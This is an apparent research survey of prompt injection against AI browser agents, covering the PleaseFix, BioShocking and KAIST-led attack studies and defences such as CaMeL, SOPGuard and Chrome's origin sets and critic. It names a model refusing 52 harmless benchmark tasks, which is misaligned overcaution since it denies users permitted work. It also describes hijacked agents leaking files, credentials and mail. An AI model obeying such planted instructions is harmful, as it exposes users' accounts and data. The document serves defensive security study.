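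The choice of model made a bigger difference. On the same 1,024 tasks, Sonnet 5 had a rate of 31% without a detector. Chen and colleagues didn't test why, but the most likely reason is that vendors now train models specifically to resist injections. So the 2025 finding still holds for add-on detectors. The best models have become considerably harder to mislead, though none of the seven models was immune.

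### What these rates leave out

Most of these tests put the injection in content that the agent retrieves. People also paste text into the chat, such as an email they want help answering, and it then arrives as part of the user's message. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that this happens when the instructions are in pasted text, and that the model became more resistant to instructions in web pages and tool results. A single score for prompt injection would not show that these two changes went in opposite directions.

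The rates also don't measure how much damage a successful injection would do in a real product. That damage depends partly on any limits that still apply after the injection misleads the model.

They also don't cover a rogue extension that issues instructions as if it were the user. Manifold's false click would have worked just as well on a model that ignored every injection in a web page.

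## Why do the same flaws recur across vendors?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found similar flaws in browser agents from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Opera and Perplexity. Some are ordinary software errors that several vendors made separately and can fix completely. Others occur because a model acts on text written by a stranger, and no vendor has completely fixed that problem. Three studies that each covered several products found flaws of both kinds.

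### PleaseFix: five browser agents

Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, named PleaseFix after ClickFix, an older scam that uses a fake error on a website to persuade visitors to paste in a command that supposedly fixes it. In PleaseFix, the attacker deceives the agent instead of the visitor, by putting instructions in something the agent has to read for its task, such as an email.

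In March, Zenity (2026) disclosed the first cases, which involved Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to deal with a meeting invitation, it also followed instructions hidden in the invitation. It read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, while the user saw the reply they expected. In a second attack, Comet misused the user's unlocked 1Password extension and gave the attacker the whole password vault. Zenity says 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in Comet.

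In August, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity presented attacks on five products. The outcomes below come from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

| Product | What the agent did in the demonstrations | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Leaked the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive, helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed the reports as "informative" |
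| Perplexity Comet | Leaked local files, gave up a password vault, gave the attacker control of the computer | Blocked access to local files, but Zenity got past the block twice |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, ordered goods for the attacker, gave access to private source code | Acknowledged the report |
| Gemini in Chrome | Gave the attacker control of the computer, deleted servers in a cloud account | Unclear |
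| Copilot in Edge | Corrupted a database, leaked the user's browsing history | Unclear |

The attack on Claude worked even in "Ask before acting" mode. In the shopping attack, OpenAI's restrictions stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so Atlas sent Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, a request to place the order, making Rufus a second confused deputy.

The attacks that took control of a computer used services running on the user's machine, such as developer tools. These services often trust any request from the same machine, just as a company's internal services may trust a fetch tool on its network. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their agents from reaching such services, but Zenity got past both blocks.

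According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Zenity reported the Claude attack in December 2025 and January 2026, and the Atlas attack in January, but neither company had patched the flaws by August. OpenAI shut down Atlas a few days after the presentation. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes and others called the behaviour intended functionality, but it doesn't identify the vendors in each group.

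Particle News reports that Zenity told Perplexity about the file theft in Comet on 22 October 2025 and that Perplexity released a fix on 23 January 2026. Zenity bypassed the fix, and an update on 13 February stopped the attack that began with a calendar invitation. Zenity later described a second way past the block on local files.

### BioShocking: six products and a puzzle

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack named after BioShock, a video game in which a character obeys orders after being conditioned to accept a false reality. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, then asked six browser agents to solve it. The final step was to copy login credentials from the user's GitHub repository and hand them over. All six agents did so without objecting. The credentials were in a harmless file LayerX had made for the test.

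| Product | Reported | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Tried a fix, which failed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |

LayerX says the technique can make an AI browser carry out any instruction, which is more than it demonstrated. In the published demonstration, the user had to visit the attacker's page and ask the agent to play the game. LayerX says an attacker could create the same false context by injecting text or corrupting the agent's memory, but the demonstration didn't show this. LayerX reports one outcome for each product and no success rate. It also doesn't say which models the six products used, so some may share a model.

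To play a game, an agent has to follow rules that come from the page, which makes the attack different from a hidden instruction in a product review. The agent's mistake was to treat a request to win the game as permission to copy credentials from another site.

### The KAIST-led study: nine products that trusted the wrong sender

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examines software that passes requests to an agent. The researchers, from KAIST in South Korea and two other universities, tested two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven assistant extensions. They presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

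Browsers run pages from different sites in separate processes, which can't read each other's memory. This helps contain an attacker who exploits a browser bug to take over the process displaying a malicious page. In an ordinary browser, the attacker then needs a second flaw, usually much harder to find, to reach other sites.

An agent has to work across sites, so its most powerful part runs outside the confined processes that display web pages. In most of the products, the user types a request into a panel, and the panel sends it as a message to a background process, which consults the model and directs the work. Lee and colleagues found that a process displaying a malicious page could send a similar message, and the agent would carry out the request in it.

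The flaws arose because the products didn't check who had sent a prompt and didn't restrict which processes could read the agent's stored data. Seven of the nine products exposed the secret key that authorises use of a language model service, and five exposed saved conversations. The HARPA AI extension kept its data in storage that web pages can't open, but its background process sent the data to a page's process when it was requested.

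In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened an unpublished paper on a test copy of a conference website and sent its abstract to the attacker. In another, Nanobrowser used the victim's saved conversations to write a convincing phishing email and sent it from the victim's Gmail account. The forged prompts failed against WebPilot because it could only read and summarise pages, but it still leaked stored data.

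All of this assumes that the attacker has already taken over the process displaying the malicious page. Lee and colleagues did so with two known bugs in an old version of Chromium. They argue that the assumption is realistic because researchers disclosed about six memory corruption bugs in Chrome each month between 2023 and 2025, and at least one every two months let an attacker run code in a page's process. But an attacker would need to find such a bug before Google fixed it, or find a victim who hadn't installed the fix.

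None of the nine products comes from a large AI company. They include Sider, an extension with six million users, and Vibe, a small project with few followers. The researchers needed source code to analyse a browser closely, which ruled out Comet and Atlas, so the study doesn't show that those products have the same flaws. Claude in Chrome did lack a similar check, though, and a rogue extension could pass as Anthropic's website without taking over any process.

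When the paper was written, only BrowserOS had fixed the reported problems. It then replaced the part that receives prompts, and Lee and colleagues confirmed that a similar attack worked on the new design, this time from an ordinary malicious page and without a browser bug.

### How well others have confirmed the findings

Most of the companies that found these flaws sell protection against them. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its Black Hat talk, and Akamai, an internet security company, has acquired LayerX. Koi, Forever Security and Unit 42's parent company are also security companies. All these companies benefit if customers conclude that AI vendors can't solve the problem themselves. That is a reason to check their broader claims, but not to dismiss attacks that have been shown to work.

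The best-confirmed findings are those that someone else could check in the software. Google checked the one about Chrome's Gemini panel, The Hacker News checked Manifold's two, and Anthropic and Arkose Labs patched the flaws behind ShadowPrompt.

PleaseFix has less outside support. Perplexity's fixes and OpenAI's acknowledgement suggest that the attacks on Comet and Atlas were real, but SecurityWeek and CTech relied on Zenity's account of what happened in the demonstrations. For BioShocking, even the vendors' responses come from LayerX. Mascellino (2026) says in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the vendors, but the article includes no replies.

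Researchers without a product to sell have found the same general weakness. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, showed that four products gave their agents enough access to get around the same-origin policy. Trail of Bits, which sells security audits, demonstrated attacks on several browsers. These results support Zenity's claim that agents weaken the separation between sites, but they don't reproduce its attacks. The Washington researchers' simple injections failed on three products that Zenity hijacked. Zenity probably put much more work into its attacks, and it doesn't report in its summaries how many attempts failed.

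### Which flaws can a vendor fix completely?

To separate ordinary software errors from those that come from the model, a vendor can ask whether an attack would still work if the model ignored every instruction in the content it read. If it would, the vendor can look for the fault in ordinary code.

| Finding | Fault in ordinary software | Fault in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | The extension accepted tasks from too many web addresses | None |
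| Chrome's Gemini panel | Extensions could alter a page that had the browser's own powers | None |
| KAIST-led study | The agent didn't check who had sent a prompt | None |
| Comet and the calendar invitation | The agent could open local files | It followed instructions in the invitation |
| BioShocking | None identified by LayerX | It treated copying credentials as part of a game |

Anthropic's patch for ShadowPrompt (The Hacker News, 2026) was a complete repair because the old puzzle page could no longer start a task, however an attacker worded the task.

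Errors like this can still go unfixed for a long time. The error behind Manifold's false click, which TechRadar reported, survived eight updates even though the fix was known and short. The limits of language models did not contribute to that delay.

The attack on Comet exploited both kinds of fault, and fixing either one could have prevented the theft of local files. A perfect block on access to local files would have stopped the theft even if the invitation had completely misled the model. But that block wouldn't have protected the user's email, which an agent may need for its work.

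### Models don't reliably separate instructions from data

All of these products depend on language models that process the user's request and a stranger's text in the same way, which is the most common explanation for why so many vendors have the same problem. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the risk of prompt injection can't be removed and that developers should limit its likelihood and impact. David C also suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

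According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the flaw rare in websites. Many websites stayed exposed for years even though developers had a complete fix. Vendors have no complete fix for prompt injection, and David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies add language models to most of their applications.

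OpenAI largely agrees. Fortune (2025) quotes a December 2025 post in which the company compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI also said that agent mode created more ways to attack Atlas, but was optimistic that it could reduce the risk by searching for new attacks automatically and responding to them quickly.

Products differ in how vulnerable they are, even if every model has this weakness. In Chen and colleagues' test, a persistent attacker got past Claude Sonnet 5 far less often than past Kimi K2. Training has evidently taught some models to distinguish instructions from data much better than others.

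The software around the model matters too. Lee and colleagues found that simple injections succeeded in 89% of attempts on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser. BrowserOS's planning component read web pages directly, whereas Nanobrowser kept page content out of its planning. In their preliminary tests, injections that needed several actions consistently failed, but Zenity's attacks involved many steps, so this limit may depend on the product or the attacker's effort.

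These differences don't refute David C's argument, which is about guarantees. A product that resists 99% of attacks is much safer than one that resists 5%, but its vendor still can't guarantee that the next unfamiliar attack will fail. A browser provides that kind of guarantee when it stops one site's script from reading another site's page.

Better separation of instructions from data might not stop BioShocking. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* attributes the attack to the agent receiving the page and the user's instructions as one stream of text. LayerX instead attributes it to an attacker's ability to change the context in which the agent interprets its task. LayerX's explanation fits the demonstration better because the user had asked the agent to play by the page's rules, so it had reason to follow them even if it knew exactly which words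 came from the page.

### Useful tasks need access to several sites

An agent would be much easier to protect if it could use only one site at a time. Lee and colleagues point out that an ordinary extension usually helps with a single site, while an agent, like a person, opens several tabs, logs in to different services and carries information between them.

Products that do less, such as WebPilot and Firefox's assistant, are safer in the ways researchers have tested. The University of Washington says there is no clear way to fix the problems without limiting what the agents can do. SecurityWeek gives much the same reason why Atlas has no easy patch.

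This explains why agents need some access across sites, but not why they have as much as they do. Comet doesn't need to read local files to accept a meeting invitation. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) lists a different lost protection for nearly every product: Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, Gemini and Edge reach services on the user's computer, Comet opens local files, and Claude runs scripts on any website. Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, argues that vendors chose to give up these protections.

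The variety in this list supports that view, since the products would presumably all have these powers if a useful agent needed them all. Perplexity could also block local files without giving up the rest of Comet's agent. In Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Stav Cohen of Zenity advises users to assume that someone will hijack the agent and to remove any access it doesn't need. The mailbox would still be exposed in a task that requires it, but many of Zenity's worst outcomes depended on other access.

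### Many products share Chromium

Ofonagoro lists five products that BragJack affected. All five rely on Chromium's extension system, so an attack that altered one agent's trusted web page could also work against the others.

Chromium's defaults may also lead developers into the same mistakes. An extension's content scripts can send messages to its background script and, unless the developer changes a setting, read much of its stored data. These defaults were convenient and often reasonable when an extension only changed a page's appearance, but they became dangerous when developers used the same messages to carry a user's orders to an agent. Most of the extensions that Lee and colleagues tested were built on the assumption that only their own trusted parts would send prompts.

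But Chromium also gives developers the means to avoid both mistakes. It records where each message came from, even if an attacker has taken over the process that sent it, and it lets developers block content scripts from accessing stored data. The vendors didn't use these protections where they needed them, so it's fairer to say that Chromium made the mistakes easy to make than that it caused them.

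A shared platform can also look more important than it is, because researchers mostly test popular products and most of those use Chromium. It can't explain prompt injection in general, since neither ShadowLeak nor Paul's attack on Claude's memory depended on the user's browser.

### Repairs often close one path

When a researcher reports an attack, the quickest repair is to block that particular attack. Zenity says Perplexity did this for Comet's local files. LayerX said the first repair for ClaudeBleed hadn't addressed the root cause. BrowserOS fixed its flaws and then made a similar mistake in a new design.

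In each case, the vendor left part of the original trust decision in place. Comet still accepted instructions from an invitation, Claude in Chrome still trusted any script on Claude's website, and the new version of BrowserOS still didn't check who was sending a prompt.

Some repairs can hold even if an agent still follows untrusted instructions, and Zenity's conclusion that such an agent leaves "almost always another way" is too pessimistic about them. Perplexity's block on local files failed because its filter was incomplete, and a vendor can complete a filter without changing how the model treats invitations. The repair for ShadowPrompt was also narrow, but it held when Koi retested it.

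Published research also gives a distorted view of how often repairs fail, because researchers who bypass a patch can publish the result, while those who try and fail usually publish nothing. The known failures show that vendors often repair too little, but we can't use them to estimate what proportion of repairs fail.

### Vulnerability or intended behaviour?

Vendors and researchers often disagree about whether there is anything to fix. Anthropic classed Zenity's reports as informative, and Perplexity closed LayerX's report on BioShocking. OpenAI declined the Washington researchers' report because it lacked a complete attack. The vendors in Trail of Bits' study declined to coordinate disclosure.

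Zenity is also inconsistent about whether to use the word "vulnerability". Its March announcement calls PleaseFix "a family of critical vulnerabilities" and quotes Bargury as saying, "This is not a bug." Later in the year, Bargury described the behaviour as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Both sides therefore seem to agree that the vendors gave the agents these abilities deliberately, but they disagree about who should be responsible when an attacker uses them.

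If a vendor accepts a report as a vulnerability, it will usually try to fix the flaw, may pay the researcher, and may publish a CVE entry so customers know which versions are affected. If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, customers may never hear about it, and other vendors are less likely to notice the same mistake in their own products.

Vendors can reasonably argue against treating every successful injection as a separate vulnerability. They already know that their models sometimes follow injected text, and some publish the rate. They may learn little from one more example, and a patch for its exact wording would do little to protect users. A vendor could learn more from a large test than from a hundred separate reports.

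That case is weaker when a report shows what an injection can reach. A user who asks Claude to summarise an inbox hasn't agreed to share a Google Drive with a stranger, and the vendor can't have intended that either, even if it intended Claude to read mail and use websites. A vendor can accept that its model will sometimes fail and still treat unnecessary access, or a missing confirmation, as a flaw with a specific fix.

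Vendors sometimes make such repairs while disputing the problem or saying little about it. According to aicentral, a commentator's newsletter, LayerX showed in October 2025 that text inside a link could make Comet leak data from connected services, and Perplexity at first said this had no security impact. A month later, another disclosure showed that part of Comet could control the user's computer without explicit permission. Perplexity disabled that feature without announcing it, according to the newsletter.

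## Which designs limit the harm even when an injection succeeds?

Even the best models sometimes follow injected instructions, so vendors and researchers have built limits that are meant to hold when this happens. Some restrict which sites an agent can use, or what it can carry between them. Others lock the agent's plan before it reads anything, remove an ability the attacker needs, or check who sent a request. Each approach makes some legitimate tasks harder or impossible.

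### Chrome's origin sets and critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits Gemini's browser agent. The model that plans the agent's actions has to read web pages, so Google assumes an injection can mislead it and puts other components between the model and the browser.

In Chrome's design, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It doesn't read web content, so a page can't give it instructions. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on pages from read-writable ones. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including an advertisement from an unlisted origin inside a listed page. A misled agent could then take data only from the listed origins and put it only into the read-writable ones. Chrome also checks any web address the model composes and allows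 only known public ones, much as OpenAI does with its index.

The other component is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, and rejects any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The planning model then tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures. An attacker can't give the critic instructions directly, but a misled planning model still chooses the actions that the critic reviews.

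Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could read frames from other origins. In August 2026, Berschadski described the same layers in *Future Mode Part 2* but did not mention whether Google had added the read-only set.

Berschadski also describes controls that businesses can use to stop an employee's agent from exporting data the employee isn't authorised to export. These are sensible, but they don't solve the confused deputy problem, because the attacker wants the agent to misuse access that the employee does have. Rules that block transfers of sensitive data, whoever requests them, are more useful against this.

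Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how many attacks the design stops or how many tasks it prevents. In Zenity's August demonstrations, Gemini in Chrome deleted servers in a cloud account. This suggests that an attacker can get past the design, assuming Google's layers were active in the version Zenity tested.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar check. They kept page content away from the agent's planning component, then had a separate model compare each proposed action with the plan, the user's request and the earlier actions. On BrowserOS, the attack success rate fell from 89% to zero, but the agent completed 14 of 100 ordinary web tasks instead of 20. On Nanobrowser, which already kept page content out of its planning, the success rate fell from 52% to zero. Completed tasks rose from 27 to 29, probably by chance.

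Keeping page content from BrowserOS's planner stopped 85 of the 100 attacks by itself, and the checking model caught the other 15. The attacks tested only one action, opening a web address, and Lee and colleagues didn't revise them to get past the checking model. That model also read the agent's stated reason for each action, which a hostile page can influence. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the checking model would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

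### Labels on data

Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, a defence that lets the agent visit any site but controls what it types there. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard records the text and labels it with the page's origin. Anything the agent derives from that text, such as a summary or an average, inherits the label. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user.

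The difficulty is deciding which labels new text should inherit. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify which earlier text the new text came from. If it attached the label of every page in the conversation, almost everything the agent typed after visiting a second site would trigger a warning. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the resulting labels scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with human-assigned labels, even when the agent had read pages from ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did less well.

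This makes the security check depend partly on a language model. Wang and colleagues tried injections designed to make the model both assign the wrong label and leak the data. These raised the violation rate only slightly, but the researchers accept that stronger injections may be possible.

On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations in BrowserOS to zero, including the leaks that occurred without an attack. It did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agent completed on four sets of tests, and it made the agent 2% to 6% slower. However, they don't count a transfer of data between origins as a violation if the user approves it, so the protection depends on whether users read the approval prompts.

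Labels can at least reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Agents that used labels and asked for approval only when an action broke a policy completed as many tasks as an agent without labels, which needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals.

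### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the planning model away from untrusted text altogether. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order.
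2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return without showing it to the privileged model.
3. When a step requires understanding a document, a quarantined model reads it and returns a result. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

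The first three steps prevent an injection from adding an action to the plan. An attacker may still be able to change the data an action uses, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong email address. The policies in the fourth step are meant to catch this. The program ties each use of the user's authority to a purpose before any text from strangers arrives, and ordinary code enforces that purpose. This is close to what Miller and colleagues required of Hardy's compiler.

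*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests support the security claim better than the performance claim. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival design completed 59 and let four attacks through. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, so CaMeL might complete more tasks with more careful preparation.

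Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. They switched off the data policies, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan. Each model faced 949 attacks.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
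| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 28% | 13% |

The task figures for Fable 5 exclude 52 of the 97 tasks. The model refused these harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

Stronger models lose less task completion with CaMeL because they are better at writing a program that anticipates what the tools will return. But those models also resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points of task completion with no measurable benefit in this test. CaMeL would help against an attacker who adapts, and in Chen and colleagues' test such an attacker got past GPT-5.5 on nearly two thirds of tasks.

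Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent discovered partway through that it needed a step its program didn't contain. An ordinary agent would have taken the extra step, but CaMeL can't, because the information that reveals the need for it might come from an attacker.

CaMeL completes even fewer tasks when its data policies are switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it completed 18 of 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies on, because they were too strict for many of the tasks. Their own system, which always enforces its rules, completed roughly twice as many runs.

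### When one agent instructs another

In the table, the few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained an injection, and the main agent passed the summary to a second agent that could send messages. CaMeL protected all three agents. But the second agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its privileged model treated the injection as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

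Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against it. The share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, from 73% to 66%, while Fable 5's stayed at 84%. The fix works only if both agents use it, so it wouldn't have stopped the Zenity attack in which ChatGPT Atlas got Amazon's assistant to place an order.

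### Checking the agent's code

In some of CaMeL's successors, the agent writes its program in a language whose compiler can reject forbidden actions before the program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which private documents arrive in a sealed container. The agent's code can process the contents only with functions that have no access to files or the network. The code could summarise a set of confidential contracts, but the compiler would reject any code that tried to send them anywhere. This protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the model.

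*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar check that doesn't require the whole plan in advance. The agent can look at a result, then write another program under the same rules or stricter ones. This avoids some of CaMeL's rigidity, but an injection in the result can influence the next program, so the developer's rules have to cover everything that matters. As with CaMeL, strict rules make the agent less useful. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's messaging suite with its data policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on.

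### Why open-ended browsing is harder

AgentDojo's tools have clear purposes, such as sending an email or reading a calendar, and they return data in a predictable form. In a browser, the agent mostly clicks and types. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. A policy that forbids sending private data to a stranger can't be applied to a click unless something reliable identifies what the click will do.

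The planner also has to prepare for pages it hasn't seen, where a cookie notice might cover the content or a button might have moved. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with alternatives for these cases, and a quarantined model checked the screen to determine which applied. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallback steps that a given run didn't use.

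They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers and desktop applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 of the tasks without isolation. With isolation, it completed 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 when allowed five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% of performance retained is for five attempts and holds only if someone can recognise the successful one. For a user who asks once, 28% is the fairer figure. Isolation also nearly doubled the number of tokens the models processed.

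An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the prepared steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the quarantined model reports that a notice is present, and the program follows its ordinary instructions for dismissing one. The agent then clicks through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first model's report, but attacks got past both defenses.

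The damage is still more limited than in an ordinary browser agent. An attacker could divert a shopping task to a different shop, but couldn't make the agent open the user's mailbox unless the program already included that step.

### Removing one ingredient

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is based on much the same idea as the lethal trifecta. Under the rule, developers should give an agent at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

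The third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so unlike Willison's test for data theft, the rule covers an agent that deletes files. The rule applies only within one session, which can be a weakness if the assistant has long-term memory, because the memory can carry a hostile page's text into another session where the assistant has different abilities.

A browser agent in the user's own browser normally has all three properties. Logged-out browsing, as in OpenAI's cloud browser before the user signs in anywhere, removes most of the agent's access to private data. A separate browser profile with only a few logins also reduces that access, but by less.

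The case for these measures doesn't depend on an attack success rate. An agent that isn't logged in to a bank can't move money from the user's account, however often its model follows injections. The drawback is just as predictable, since every task that needs the missing ability fails.

### Checking who sent the request

The designs so far treat the user's request as genuine. If a rogue extension sent it, CaMeL would write a faithful plan for the attacker, and Chrome's critic would approve actions that serve the attacker's goal. Lee and colleagues' guidelines for developers deal with this more directly:

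1. Accept a prompt only from the assistant's own panel, relying on the browser's record of where each message came from.
2. Stop the processes that display web pages from reading the assistant's stored data.
3. If the part of the assistant that runs in a web page needs a stored setting, return only items from a short list of harmless ones. Saved conversations and secret keys should stay in the background process.
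4. Make sure that the agent's actions still reflect what the user asked for, as their checking model does.

The fourth guideline protects against instructions hidden in web content. Lee and colleagues wrote the other three to protect against an attacker who has taken over a page's process, but the first also helps against a rogue extension. For instance, if Claude in Chrome accepted tasks only from its own side panel, it would reject tasks that an extension sent from Claude's website.

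This works only if other extensions can't alter the panel. Until Google fixed the flaw in January 2026, extensions could alter the Gemini application in Chrome's panel, so a check on the panel's address would have accepted the attacker's code. An assistant whose chat box is on an ordinary web page has the same problem. The vendor must first move the chat box somewhere extensions can't reach, or the browser must keep extensions out of the page.

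Lee and colleagues provide example code for the first three guidelines but don't measure how the guidelines affect task completion. Users should lose little, because they can still type any request into the panel, but they could no longer start a task from elsewhere, such as a button on the vendor's website.

### The same inbox under each design

Suppose again that a user asks for a summary of twenty unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to find a login code in another message and send it to a stranger. The table shows what would happen under each design if the model followed that instruction. The entry for the Rule of Two assumes that the developer has allowed the agent to read mail but not to send it or access the web.

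| Design | Emailing the code from the mailbox | Typing the code into the attacker's site | False summary | A legitimate task it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin sets and critic | The critic should reject it | Blocked unless the gating function accepts the site | Permitted | Following a link in an email to an unexpected site |
| SOPGuard | Permitted | Asks the user | Permitted | Copying a tracking number into a courier's site |
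| CaMeL | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted | Doing whatever a manager's emails ask |
| Rule of Two | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted | Replying to a message |
| Prompts only from the panel | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Starting a task from a button on a website |

Chrome's origin sets don't stop the agent from sending the code by email. The agent has to click to open each message, so the webmail site must be in the read-writable set, and an agent that can click and type there can also send mail. The remaining defenses are the critic and Chrome's confirmation before sending. The critic should flag the email because sending a message isn't part of a summary, though it might not if the user's request had been vaguer.

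SOPGuard permits the email because the login code and the form for writing a message belong to the same origin. An origin identifies only the site, so every message in the mailbox has the same label, whether the user's bank or the attacker wrote it.

CaMeL's program for this request would fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. It has no step for sending anything, and the injection can't add one. If the user had also asked the agent to email the summary to a colleague, the injection might get the code into the summary, but the message would still go to the colleague. A request to reply to whoever asked for a report is harder to protect, because the recipient's address has to come from the mailbox, where the attacker can supply one. Only a data policy or an approval prompt could then stop the message.

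With logged-out browsing, the agent couldn't open the mailbox, which would prevent the theft but also the summary. A separate profile signed in only to the webmail would allow the summary and protect the user's other accounts, but it wouldn't protect the login code.

Accepting prompts only from the panel does not stop this attack, because the user did ask for the summary. It is the only design in the table aimed at stopping a rogue extension from sending the assistant a request to forward the login code. The other designs would help against such a request only where they limit what any request can do, for example by denying the assistant permission to send mail.

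None of the designs prevents a false summary. Suppose the hostile email instead makes the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank details. The agent has only written the summary the user asked for, so it has taken no forbidden action and sent no data to the wrong place. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this limit. It stops untrusted content from causing actions outside the agent's permissions, but not from influencing the agent.

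CaMeL could contain the problem if its program had the quarantined model summarise each of the twenty emails separately. The hostile email could then falsify its own summary but not change or hide the other nineteen summaries. If the model summarised all twenty together, one email could distort the whole result. Even with separate summaries, the user would see a false report about the supplier and might pay the wrong account without any further help from the assistant.
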